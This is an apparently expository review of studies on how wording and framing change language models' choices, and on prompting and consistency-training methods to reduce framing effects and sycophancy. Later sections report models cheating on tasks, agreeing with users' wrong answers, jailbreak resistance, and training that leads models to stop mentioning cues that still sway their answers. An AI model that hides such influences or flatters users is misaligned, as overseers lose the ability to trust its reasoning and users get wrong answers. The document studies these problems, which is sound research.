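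The two probabilities in each pair are exact complements, but a user who writes about the chance of failing may be worried, and a human adviser might respond to that. Zhang and colleagues also point out that most scenarios don't say what the user values, so more than one recommendation could be defensible. Even so, two users with the same prospects would often get different advice.

### Choosing between a sure option and a gamble

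*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the disease problem. Its four scenarios are an outbreak that threatens 600 people, a reserve fund of $600,000, a storm that threatens 600 pieces of municipal equipment, and a wildfire that threatens 600 hectares. The sure option saves a third of whatever is at risk, and the gamble saves all or nothing. Each model answered every scenario many times in each of two wordings, one describing what would be saved and the other what would be lost.

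Before choosing, a model could sometimes open some of seven information cards about the options, with a limit of two, three or four. The cards covered topics such as cost, timing, side effects and the worst case. The table gives the net shift, in percentage points, towards the sure option when the options were described as gains rather than losses.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
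|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, five of the six models had net shifts above 40 points. With four cards, four of the models were down to 10 points or less, but GPT-4o-mini's shift was larger than with none.

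It is hard to tell why the cards helped. One card describes outcomes as saved and another describes them as lost, so a model that opens both sees both framings. But most of the cards also give reasons not to gamble. Since the models gambled mainly when the wording was about losses, those reasons would shrink the gap even if the models were just as sensitive to wording as before. The prompt format also differed between the no-card and two-card conditions.

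In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining shift came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths. With cards available, these models chose the sure option in 73% and 66% of runs of that scenario, and in at least 96% of runs of every other scenario. That scenario also most resembles the original disease problem. The models may have been responding to a familiar text or to the mention of death, and Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which.

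They also gave the scenarios and cards to 198 students at Penn State. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the sure option 69% of the time with the gain wording and 49% with the loss wording. There was no clear difference after they had opened more cards. But every student read the outbreak and fund scenarios worded as gains, then the storm and wildfire scenarios worded as losses. The students' gap therefore mixes the effects of wording, topic and order, so it can't be compared directly with the gaps in the table.

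All six models in this experiment answered immediately. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, may do better. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues (2026), in which conversational models were sensitive to gain and loss wording in risky choices but reasoning models largely were not. Reasoning doesn't seem to prevent the effect entirely, since Qwen3-VL-235B wrote out its reasoning in the advice experiment and still changed its recommendation in about a fifth of pairs. Perhaps reasoning helps most when the problem lends itself to calculation, such as a choice between saving 200 lives and a one-third chance of saving 600.

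### A vote described in two ways

In the largest experiment, from March 2026, Wang and Zhang asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine being a living person voting for option A or option B (*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*). The first text says that anyone who chooses A will survive, and that anyone who chooses B will die if less than 50% of people choose B. The second says that those who choose B will die if more than 50% choose A, and that everyone will survive if more than 50% choose B. Each model answered each text 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of replies to the first text and 68.8% of replies to the second.

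Wang and Zhang call the two texts logically equivalent, but one can be true while the other is false. If most people choose A and then everybody dies, the first text is false, because it guarantees that A voters survive. The second can still be true, because it doesn't say what happens to A voters when A wins. If most people choose B and the B voters die anyway, the second text is false, but the first can still be true, because it doesn't say what happens to B voters when B wins. The second text also doesn't specify what happens in an exact tie.

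Most readers would probably fill these gaps in the same way, so the logical differences may not matter much. The more important difference is in what the texts suggest about how others will vote. The first offers a personal guarantee for choosing A and never mentions everyone surviving, while the second presents B as the way to save everybody. If all the voters read the same text, a reader can expect few votes for B after the first and many after the second. The models' own answers fit this, because if their replies had been the votes, choosing B would have been fatal under the first text and safe under the second.

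A voter who switches from A to B may be making a sensible guess about other people. The experiment shows that wording can greatly change what models choose, but it is weak evidence that they treat equivalent problems inconsistently.

The effect also varied widely between model families. The three Mistral models never chose B under the first text and always chose it under the second. The three DeepSeek models chose B 25% of the time under the first text and 35% under the second, a difference that could easily be chance. The share choosing B rose from 0.3% to 25.4% in replies where the model reasoned first, and from 5.4% to 81.1% in the other replies. Wang and Zhang present this comparison as exploratory, and they did not randomly assign models to reason or not.

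### Steady choices and shifting probabilities

A model's choices can stay almost the same while the probabilities behind them change a lot. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested a model called Jev in October 2026. Jev is built to make quick decisions inside other software. It picks an option from a list and gives each option a probability, instead of writing text.

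With the original framing problem, Jev chose the sure option in all 500 runs with the gain wording and in 485 of 500 (97%) with the loss wording. The wording barely changed its choices, but the probability it gave to the gamble was on average 34.3 percentage points higher with the loss wording.

Jev chose the sure option with both wordings, but its confidence scores show that the decision was much closer with the wording about losses. When there are two options, the score is twice the larger probability minus 1. The score was about 90% with the wording about gains, so Jev gave the sure option a probability of about 95%. With the wording about losses, the score was between 16% and 25%, so the probability was about 60%.

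This matters when software uses the probabilities. For example, a program might act on Jev's choice only if its probability is at least 80%, and otherwise pass the case to a person. It would act under one wording and pass the case on under the other, although Jev's choice was the same.

Imperatrice and colleagues also tried an edited scenario, in which Jev chose the sure option in all 1,000 runs. This time the wording about losses lowered the gamble's probability by 10.7 points. Two scenarios are too few to establish which direction is typical of Jev, but its probabilities depended on the wording in both.

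### Naming the experiment

Framing problems are famous, so models have probably read about them in training, which could make a model look better at them than it is. In another test, Jev had to say whether it was more probable that a person has a certain occupation, or that the person has that occupation and also belongs to an activist group. The second can't be more probable, because everyone it describes also fits the first. Jev was right in all 500 runs of the well-known version and wrong in all 500 runs of an edited one. Across 30 further problems of this kind, it was wrong 54% of the time.

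Familiarity may also produce a bias that a model would not otherwise show. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated classic psychology experiments on language models. Some prompts named the experiment, and others presented the same task as routine. Bose ran the framing experiment on one model, gpt-oss-120B, with one textbook scenario and one invented scenario.

When the prompt did not name the experiment, the model almost always chose the sure option, and the net shift was 2 percentage points in both scenarios. When the prompt named it, the net shift was 62 points in the textbook scenario and 79 points in the invented one. In the textbook scenario, the model chose the sure option in 99.4% of runs with the wording about gains and 37.5% with the wording about losses.

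The effect was no smaller in the invented scenario, so the model can't simply have been repeating the percentages from the famous study. It may have learned how people generally respond in framing experiments and done the same. Bose does not conclude that the model recognised the experiment, because the prompt supplied the name, which may have worked as an instruction. One way to test this would be to give the model the wrong name and see whether its behaviour follows the name or the task.

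The same model behaved similarly in a test of conformity, in which five scripted participants gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. It never went along with them when the task seemed routine, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. When it conformed, it sometimes stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in either case.

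Some models show a framing effect even when the prompt does not name the experiment. Chandramouli and Gernand's prompts contained only the scenario and its options, and all six of their models showed large effects. But Bose's result is a reason for caution about anything a model does after an evaluator has asked it to compare two framings. Two versions of a disease problem side by side are easy to recognise as a psychology experiment, so the model's next choice may imitate how a participant would behave.

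### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Other experiments test whether a model uses the knowledge it has. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin with why exams work for people. An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but that is enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and will also write faulty haikus.

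Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a "keystone" if a person can answer them all correctly only by understanding a concept. If a language model can misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't, it might answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the Potemkin story.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to use them in three kinds of task. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Their measure, the potemkin rate, is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it has defined correctly. A model can get half the answers right in the classification task by guessing, so the researchers doubled the error rate there so that guessing would give a rate of 1.

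| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Write an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. Asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme. It then said that the word didn't rhyme.

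The models also gave inconsistent answers about their own examples. Mancoridis and colleagues asked a model to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether the result was an example. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model.

Some of the errors in the table may have other causes. Writing a sonnet takes skill as well as knowledge of the definition, and experts could disagree about whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. Mancoridis and colleagues examined the errors and judged that people who understood the concepts would not make them, but they did not test a comparison group of people. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may apply definitions better.

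A correct definition may be good evidence that a person understands a concept, but Frisch's students showed that affirming an equivalence is not good evidence that a person will choose consistently. The argument against relying on a model's affirmation therefore holds even if models misunderstand things only in the ways people do.

### Stating a rule and contradicting it

When a definition is in words, people can disagree about whether a later answer conflicts with it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, avoided that problem by having models state rules as computer programs. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each of which shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

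In September 2026, Beger and colleagues reported results for five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a model wrote a program that applied the rule. In others, it judged whether new pairs followed the rule, made up a new pair, repaired a faulty pair, or worked backwards from a second grid to the first. The researchers could then run the program to check whether it agreed with most of these other answers.

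Beger and colleagues highlight cases in which a model wrote a correct program but got another task wrong. On the public puzzles, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21.1% of the time. This low figure is unsurprising, because a correct program will usually disagree with a wrong answer. A more informative measure is how often any answer, right or wrong, contradicted the model's own correct program. By their counts, this happened in about 8% of some 20,600 answers on the public puzzles and about 24% of some 900 answers on a set of 50 new ones.

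The models had probably seen the public puzzles in training, which may explain the lower rate on them. The 24% is less certain because correct programs were rare on the new puzzles. The best model wrote a correct program in only 25% of attempts.

Much of the contradiction may also be ordinary variation between runs. Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five kinds of task once, and in 20.2% when given one kind five times, so repeating a task exposed failures almost as often as changing it did.

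Each conversation also began with only the example grids, so the model had to work out the rule each time. A contradictory answer could mean that it failed to apply the right rule, or that it settled on a different rule in that conversation. The effect is the same for anyone relying on the model, because its correct program was in another conversation and could not guide the later answer.

### Knowing what a word refers to

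In *PotARCin* and the potemkin experiments, the models applied a rule or concept to new cases. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, November 2026) instead tested household agents twice on the same pairs of words, once for whether they could match the words and once for whether they acted on the match. The agents were small language models that moved through a simulated house by reading descriptions and choosing actions. Their developers had trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A typical instruction was to put a book in the "sidetable", the simulation's own label. A reworded instruction might call the book a novel, or the sidetable an end table.

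To test recognition, Kim and colleagues gave each model a reworded name and the complete list of object labels, and asked which label the name matched. The models with 7 billion parameters were right nearly 80% of the time, compared with 1.2% for random guessing. Training them as agents had barely changed this score.

The same models did much worse in the house. With the original instructions, they completed between 76% and 96% of tasks. When a synonym replaced an object's label, they typically completed fewer than 20%. Often the agent had found the right object and left it where it was. Kim and colleagues counted the steps at which the target was in view and the agent had not yet taken it. The trained agents took it at over 90% of those steps when the instruction used the original label, and at 20% to 56% when it used a synonym. (An agent that always hesitated for one step before taking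 the object would score 50%, so these figures include delays as well as outright failures.)

The agent has less information in the house than in the recognition test, where it can see from the complete list that "book" is the best match for "novel". It has seen only some of the house's objects, and something labelled "novel" might be in a drawer it hasn't opened. It can therefore be reasonable to leave the book and keep looking, just as it can be reasonable to read "400 people will die" differently when the other version isn't shown. This justifies a delay, but an agent that never comes back for the book has failed to use what it knows.

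These are very small models trained on a narrow set of instructions. Larger models that had not been trained for the task also did worse after rewording, though the drop was usually smaller. The largest, with 24 billion parameters, lost about a fifth of its success rate across all the kinds of rewording.

### Affirmation and treatment on the same framing pairs

Frisch measured whether participants affirmed that two framings were equivalent and whether they treated them that way, using the same framing pairs for both. None of the language model studies reported here did this; the framing experiments measured only how models treated the framings. The household experiment measured recognition and action on the same items, but the items were names of objects, and the models were much weaker than the ones people use for advice. None of these experiments tested the strongest general models of late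 2026.

This evidence therefore does not show how often a current model affirms an equivalence and then violates it. The models in the advice experiment would probably affirm almost every pair, since a 60% chance of success leaves a 40% chance of failure. They gave different recommendations in 32.4% of pairs. If they affirmed 95% of all pairs, subtracting the other 5%, as was done for Frisch's students, would leave at least 27.4% that they affirmed and still answered differently. Judging by the repeated runs, chance might account for about 7 points of that.

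Some of those affirmations might also reflect a tendency to agree with whatever the evaluator asks. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, asked nine openly available models leading questions about cases in law, medicine and finance. For example, one question asks whether a case is about courts, and another states that it is *not* about courts and asks the model to confirm this. These questions are not framing pairs, because their correct answers are opposite. But most of the models were more accurate when the right answer was yes than when it was no, which suggests that they tend to agree.

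Asking GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-235B whether the two framings are equivalent would probably not distinguish them either. Both can subtract 60 from 100, but GPT-4o-mini changed its advice roughly three times as often when the framing changed.

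## Asking or training a language model to be consistent

The simplest way to get a language model to treat two framings alike is to tell it to be careful. Unlike an affirmation from an earlier conversation, this instruction is in the context when the model answers. But it doesn't contain the other framing, so the model still has to work out whether the wording is affecting its answer.

### Instructions

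Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested debiasing instructions on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Their questions about judgment cover 30 kinds of bias, including framing, with 100 pairs of questions for each kind. In each pair, only one question contains something meant to bias the answer. For example, one pair has the model play a marketing manager estimating how likely a planned line of eco-friendly cleaning products is to succeed, and the second version adds that another company recently did well with a similar line. The model answers in steps of ten, from 0% to 100%.

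Huang and colleagues count an answer as accurate if it matches the model's own answer to the question without the biasing material, so accuracy here measures consistency. When they told the models to think carefully and decide only on the objective facts and expected outcomes, accuracy on the framing questions rose from 17.7% to 24.3%, averaged over the three models. About three answers in four still did not match.

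Even this gain is uncertain, because chance could produce a rise nearly as large with about 300 pairs (100 for each model), and framing was among the five kinds of bias, out of 30, that improved most. Some losses were much larger. On questions about hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue rewards that come soon, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 42.8% to 21.8%. Average accuracy across all the judgment questions fell by 4.4 percentage points.

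Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction interferes with rules of thumb that work well for money and time. The measure may also explain part of the result. If an instruction makes a model more cautious in general, its answers will differ from those it gave without the instruction, even if the biasing material no longer affects it. Some of that material is also real evidence. A competitor's success with a similar product is a reason to expect this one to succeed, so the manager who ignores it scores as more accurate but may not be making a better decision.

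Instructions worked better when they nearly gave the answer. In questions about stereotypes, a model might read that someone invited a British friend and a Japanese friend to a gathering, then be asked which friend was rude. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. When the models were told to avoid stereotypes and say "Unknown" if unsure, accuracy rose by 5.9 points. Developers can write such an instruction only for questions they already know the answer to, so they can't write one for the disease problem.

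Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, found that earlier prompting methods meant to stabilise a model's decisions made it more sensitive to framing. They worked mainly with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and with dilemmas from medicine, law, ethics and family or work roles. They retold each dilemma to emphasise a particular value, to stress short-term or long-term consequences, or to sound more vivid. The models changed their decisions in 28.6% of cases on average. Rewording without any such emphasis changed about 18% of decisions (the average of their figures for the three models), so much of the instability had little to do with framing. Some of the retellings may also change the facts. A model could reasonably be quicker to censor a post described as "unsafe for people" than one described as "a contested idea".

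### Supplying the other framing

A prompt can also bring in the framing that the user left out. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, have the model write it, in a procedure with four steps:

1. The model answers the question as the user asked it.
2. It decides whether the wording is positive or negative and rewrites the question in the opposite framing.
3. It reads both versions and writes a short guideline for answering them fairly and consistently.
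4. It revises its first answer to fit the guideline.

Lim and colleagues tested DeFrame on eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One of their tests uses questions like the one about the rude guest. Each describes two people from different groups without enough information to choose between them, and asks either a negative question or a neutral or positive one. Each model gets a bias score for each framing, with zero meaning no leaning towards or against the stereotype. The difference between the two scores is the framing disparity. On questions about disability, for example, Llama-3.2-3B scored −13.3 with the positive framing and 28.1 with the negative one, a disparity of 41.4 points. DeFrame reduced the disparity by 92% on average across the models, and the bias itself by 93%.

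The method needs four calls to the model per question, while the prompting methods that Lim and colleagues compared it with need one to three. Those prompting methods usually reduced the average bias but often left a gap between the framings, and they sometimes widened that gap in a test of yes-or-no decisions about people.

When an evaluator asks a model whether two framings are equivalent, the model's affirmation stays in that conversation. DeFrame instead gives the model the second framing while it answers the user's question, so the model doesn't have to think of it unprompted. The guideline then tries to decide which answer both framings should get, since knowing that they are equivalent isn't enough to decide this.

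People who see both framings often repeat their first answer, and a model revising its own answer could do the same. But Lim and colleagues ran the whole procedure separately for each starting framing, so if the models had kept their first answers, the disparity would have stayed the same.

It is less clear that the opposite framing caused the reduction in disparity. Lim and colleagues added the components one at a time, and the table shows how much disparity remained in Llama-3.1-8B. The last column comes from a different test, which measures how often a model gives a harmful response to prompts about stereotypes.

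| Components used | Disability | Gender | Race | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Revision | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Revision and guideline | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Revision, guideline and opposite framing | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The opposite framing made a large difference to the disability questions and very little to the rest. Most of the improvement came from having the model revise its answer and write a guideline.

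These tests are also easier than the disease problem in one respect, because the right answer to every question about the two people is that the information is insufficient. A model that gives this answer more readily will improve on both bias and disparity, and a guideline about fairness favours it under either framing. In the disease problem, a guideline would have to favour either the sure programme or the gamble, and DeFrame does not ensure that a guideline written after reading about lives saved would favour the same option as one written after reading about deaths.

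Like the net shift, the disparity is a difference between averages, so Lim and colleagues' results don't show how many questions got the same answer both times.

### Self-critique

The last step of DeFrame is a form of self-critique, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that models of the time usually failed to improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones.

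That finding no longer holds in general. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding them for correct answers, and these models often notice a mistake and go back while they are still working. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) helps explain what the older kind of model lacked. It compares how models handle an error in their own output with how they handle the same error from someone else. On average, the models missed 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from someone else, so they had the knowledge to correct these errors but often didn't use it.

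*Cross-Context Review* (March 2026) moves the review to a fresh session, without the earlier conversation in the model's context. This is a sensible response to the blind spot, since the model then receives its own work as if it came from another source.

However, a framing effect is hard to detect from a single answer. In the disease problem, either option is defensible on its own, so a reviewer who sees one question and one answer can't spot an inconsistency. The question's original wording may also influence the reviewer just as it influenced the answer. A fresh session would help much more if it contained both versions and the model's answers to both, but someone would first have to ask the model the other version.

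Reasoning before answering doesn't remove the influence of irrelevant wording either. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models on multiple-choice questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 10.9% to 18.1% of the time. They would have made some of these mistakes without the suggestion, but it clearly accounted for many of them.

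### Training a model to copy its own answers

Training can change how a model treats a framing without relying on the model to detect anything. Most of the research concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view. The usual method is bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024.

The method needs pairs of prompts. In an example from Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, the altered prompt *x*′ asks for 2 + 2, offers 5 as answer A and 4 as answer B, and adds that the user likes answer A. The plain prompt *x* leaves out the user's opinion. The original model answers *x*, and the developer keeps that response, *y*. The developer then trains the model to give *y* in response to *x*′, by adjusting its parameters to minimise

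−log *p*(*y* | *x*′)

where *p*(*y* | *x*′) is the probability that the model gives the response *y* to the altered prompt. This quantity, called the loss, is about 2.3 when the probability is 10% and about 0.1 when it is 90%. Minimising it therefore makes the model more likely to respond to the altered prompt as it once responded to the plain one.

The training uses the model's own answers, so nobody has to write a correct one for each question. It acts directly on the model's response to the altered prompt, so the trained model doesn't need to recall the plain prompt or recognise that the two are equivalent. The new parameters carry over into every later conversation.

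Irpan and colleagues compared this method, which trains what the model writes, with one that trains its internal state just before it starts writing. The second method matches the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. The loss is the average squared distance between the activations for *x*′ and those that the original model had for *x*, calculated only over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

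The researchers first tested whether matching activations could work at all on a small model, Gemma 2 2B. They copied the activations from the plain prompt into the model while it processed the altered one. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Copying requires the plain prompt, which a developer won't have for real conversations. When they instead trained the model to produce similar activations by itself, it avoided the wrong suggestion 64% of the time.

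The two kinds of training reduced sycophancy about equally well in Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without lowering accuracy on the plain questions. But they changed the models in different ways. In one model that Irpan and colleagues examined, training on responses moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, even though the answers became more alike. So similar answers don't show that a model processes two prompts in the same way.

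Researchers can also alter a model's activations without training it. Huang and colleagues estimated the direction in which biasing material shifts the activations, then subtracted that direction while the model was answering. This reduced their measure of bias by 26% to 32%. But subtracting a random direction worked nearly as well, and correcting judgment biases lowered Qwen2.5-72B's scores on 25 tests of general ability by an average of 19 points. Much of the reduction in bias may have come from disturbing the model rather than removing a specific bias.

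In bias-augmented training, the developer collects the target responses once, before training starts. Han and colleagues argue that models then tend to memorise the form of those responses. In their alternative, the model being trained writes its own response to the altered prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, given the plain prompt, calculates how probable each token of that response is. Training then makes the model less likely to write tokens to which the frozen copy gave a low probability.

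The table shows how often Han and colleagues' three models chose a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

| | No training | Fixed target responses | Model's own current responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| Range across models | 10.9–18.1% | 6.7–12.9% | 6.7–8.6% |

Some of these choices have nothing to do with the suggestion, so a better measure is the net shift, which is how much more often a model chooses an answer when the user suggests it. Training on the model's own current responses reduced the net shift to 1–3 percentage points, about a quarter of its original size. For each model, the final answers to the plain and altered prompts matched in at least 88% of cases, and sampling probably accounts for some of the mismatches.

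In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a user asks how inflation affects saving and adds that the answer is C, that it forces households to save more. The correct answer is D, that it discourages saving. The model trained on fixed responses produced an argument that households may have to save more as money loses value, and chose C. The model trained on its own current responses reasoned to D. The first model had learned to ignore many suggestions, but it still produced an argument for this one.

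### Side effects

Training on fixed responses can also damage abilities unrelated to sycophancy. In Han and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the scores of one model, gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 percentage points on three tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. Their own method kept the model's scores within about 7 points of the original ones.

A model can also learn to ignore too much. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Training on responses cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also answered substantially fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, such as those written in the style of a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would correct this.

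Training a model to respond consistently to different framings could likewise teach it to ignore wording that matters. For example, a model trained to give the same answer whether a death rate covers all causes or only the disease would be consistent but wrong. Developers would therefore have to check that the framings in each training pair are equivalent, as carefully as evaluators check their test pairs.

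### Kinds of wording left out of training

No developer can train on every possible framing pair, so it matters whether consistency extends to new kinds. Han and colleagues tested their models on new questions, but the users' suggestions had the same format as in training. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They trained two models to ignore one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer that the user attributes to someone else. They then tested the models on five other kinds, including a user's stated preference, a fun fact about a wrong option, and a black square marking it.

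Bias-augmented training made both models less likely to follow the kind of cue they had trained on. On average, it also made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to follow the other kinds. It did not do this for gpt-oss-20b, mainly because that model became more likely to follow one of them. For that cue, the experimenters made it appear that the model had given a wrong answer earlier in the conversation, then asked it to explain its reasoning.

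Training a model on one behaviour can change even a quite different one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Gemma-3-27B on responses to jailbreaks reduced a measure of sycophancy by 58%, though the training data contained no sycophancy. But the same model did no better than before on the paper's jailbreak test, so it is hard to say what it had learned.

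Gautam and colleagues also trained the model to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers. Its signs of frustration nearly disappeared, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. They think the model had learned to stay engaged under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone pressing for dangerous information. They also report that none of their methods worked on one established sycophancy test.

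In all of these sycophancy experiments, the altered prompt is a plain question with something added, so the model can learn to ignore the addition and answer the question. In the disease problem, the wording that differs between the two versions is part of the question. A model that ignored "400 people will die" would be missing the description of that option. Success at ignoring a user's opinion is therefore only weak evidence that similar training would make a model consistent across descriptions of gains and losses.

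### Influence that the model stops mentioning

Bias-augmented training teaches a model to reproduce the whole response that the original model wrote without seeing the cue, including any reasoning before the answer. Because that response never mentions the cue, the trained model may learn to leave the cue out of its reasoning even when the cue still affects its answer.

Imran and colleagues looked for this by selecting questions where adding a cue had changed the model's answer to the one the cue suggested, and counting how many responses mentioned the cue. After bias-augmented training, both models mentioned it substantially less often, including for kinds of cue they had not trained on. This makes the cue's influence harder to detect by reading a model's reasoning.

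Part of the drop could have a more innocent explanation. Sampling can also change an answer, so if training makes the cues influence answers less often, a larger share of the remaining changes will be due to chance. A faithful explanation need not mention a cue that had no effect. But this can't explain the result for gpt-oss-20b on the untrained cues, because it followed them about as often as before, on average, and still mentioned them less.

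Imran and colleagues propose training only on the behaviour that should match. Their method, rate matching, generates 128 responses to each prompt and calculates *p*, the share that choose the suggested answer. It compares this with *r*, the corresponding share for the plain prompt. Each response to the altered prompt then earns a reward of

−(*p* − *r*)(*T* − *p*)

where *T* is 1 if the response chose the suggested answer and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the model chooses that answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that chooses it earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, while any other response earns 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. Training favours the better-rewarded responses until the two rates meet, at which point the reward is zero for everyone. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model remains free to mention the cue.

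Rate matching reduced cue-following in both models on the kinds of cue left out of training, and neither model became significantly less likely to mention those cues. On the trained cue, it reduced cue-following less than bias-augmented training did, and gpt-oss-20b mentioned the cue less often after rate matching. Rewarding only the answer therefore weakens the pressure to hide an influence but doesn't remove it. Rate matching takes far more computation per training question than bias-augmented training, but it needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000.

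### Choosing which answer to copy

Every method that trains a model to respond to one prompt as it does to a reference prompt also copies any mistakes in the reference response. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe. To avoid this in their jailbreak experiments, they kept only harmful requests that the model had refused when they were stated plainly.

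In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in specific ways, then applied seven consistency training methods, including the two that Irpan and colleagues compared. In models trained to cheat on tasks, the most successful methods reduced cheating in about 80% of runs. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers as well. The methods reduced this sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs, and more often increased it.

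Part of the explanation is how some of these methods choose their training data. In one, the model writes three responses to a prompt and is trained on the one to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose 40% of its responses agree with the user's mistake, and these are always more probable than the others. The method then picks a response that agrees unless all three avoid the mistake, so 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of the training examples repeat it. If the responses that agree were always less probable, only 0.4³, or 6%, of the examples would repeat the mistake. Africa and Mani prove more generally that choosing the highest-scoring response increases a bad behaviour if higher-scoring responses are more likely to show it.

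Choosing between responses doesn't explain all the results. Africa and Mani found that where behaviour improved, much of the improvement came from training the models on their own output. Bias-augmented training, which doesn't choose between responses either, also increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. This conflicts with the reductions that Irpan and Han and their colleagues found, perhaps because Africa and Mani started with models that had just learned to agree with users. Their percentages are also shares of runs, so they don't measure how large the changes were.

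For sycophancy, the prompt without the user's opinion is the obvious reference, because it is the better guide to what the model should do. Neither version of the disease problem is a better guide than the other. A model trained with the lives-saved version as the reference would probably choose the sure programme under both wordings, and one trained with the deaths version as the reference would probably gamble under both. Either model would satisfy description invariance, and the developer would have decided between them by choosing the reference.

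Rate matching can avoid favouring one version by pulling both rates towards their average. Suppose a model chooses the sure programme 72% of the time when it reads about lives saved and 22% when it reads about deaths, the same rates as respondents in the original experiment. Successful training would bring both rates to 47%, so the net shift would be zero and the wording would no longer affect the model's choice. But if the model still sampled each answer independently, two people who asked about the same epidemic, one with each wording, would get opposite advice 50% of the time (2 × 0.47 × 0.53), compared with 62% before training.

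## Language models' reports about their own behaviour

An evaluator who wants more than an affirmation of equivalence may ask a model whether it would answer both framings the same way or, if it has just answered one, whether the wording influenced its answer. The replies are self-reports, which are statements a system makes about its own behaviour, dispositions or inner states. Verifying them requires different evidence from verifying a statement about the problem.

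| Statement | What it is about | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "These framings are equivalent" | The problem | Arithmetic, and a search that finds no situation in which only one description is true |
| "I would answer them alike" | Answers in other conversations | Many separate answers to each framing |
| "The wording did not affect me" | The cause of one answer | Reruns of the prompt with only the wording changed |

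Anyone can check the claim of equivalence without knowing anything about the model. A model's claim about what caused its answer is the hardest to check, because it concerns what the model would have answered with different wording. Suppose a model chooses the sure programme as often as the original respondents did, in 72 of 100 runs with the lives-saved wording and 22 of 100 with the deaths wording. At least 50 of those 72 answers (69%) then depended on the wording. If the model adds "the wording did not affect me" to all 72, the statement is false in at least 50 of them, though the evaluator can't tell which.

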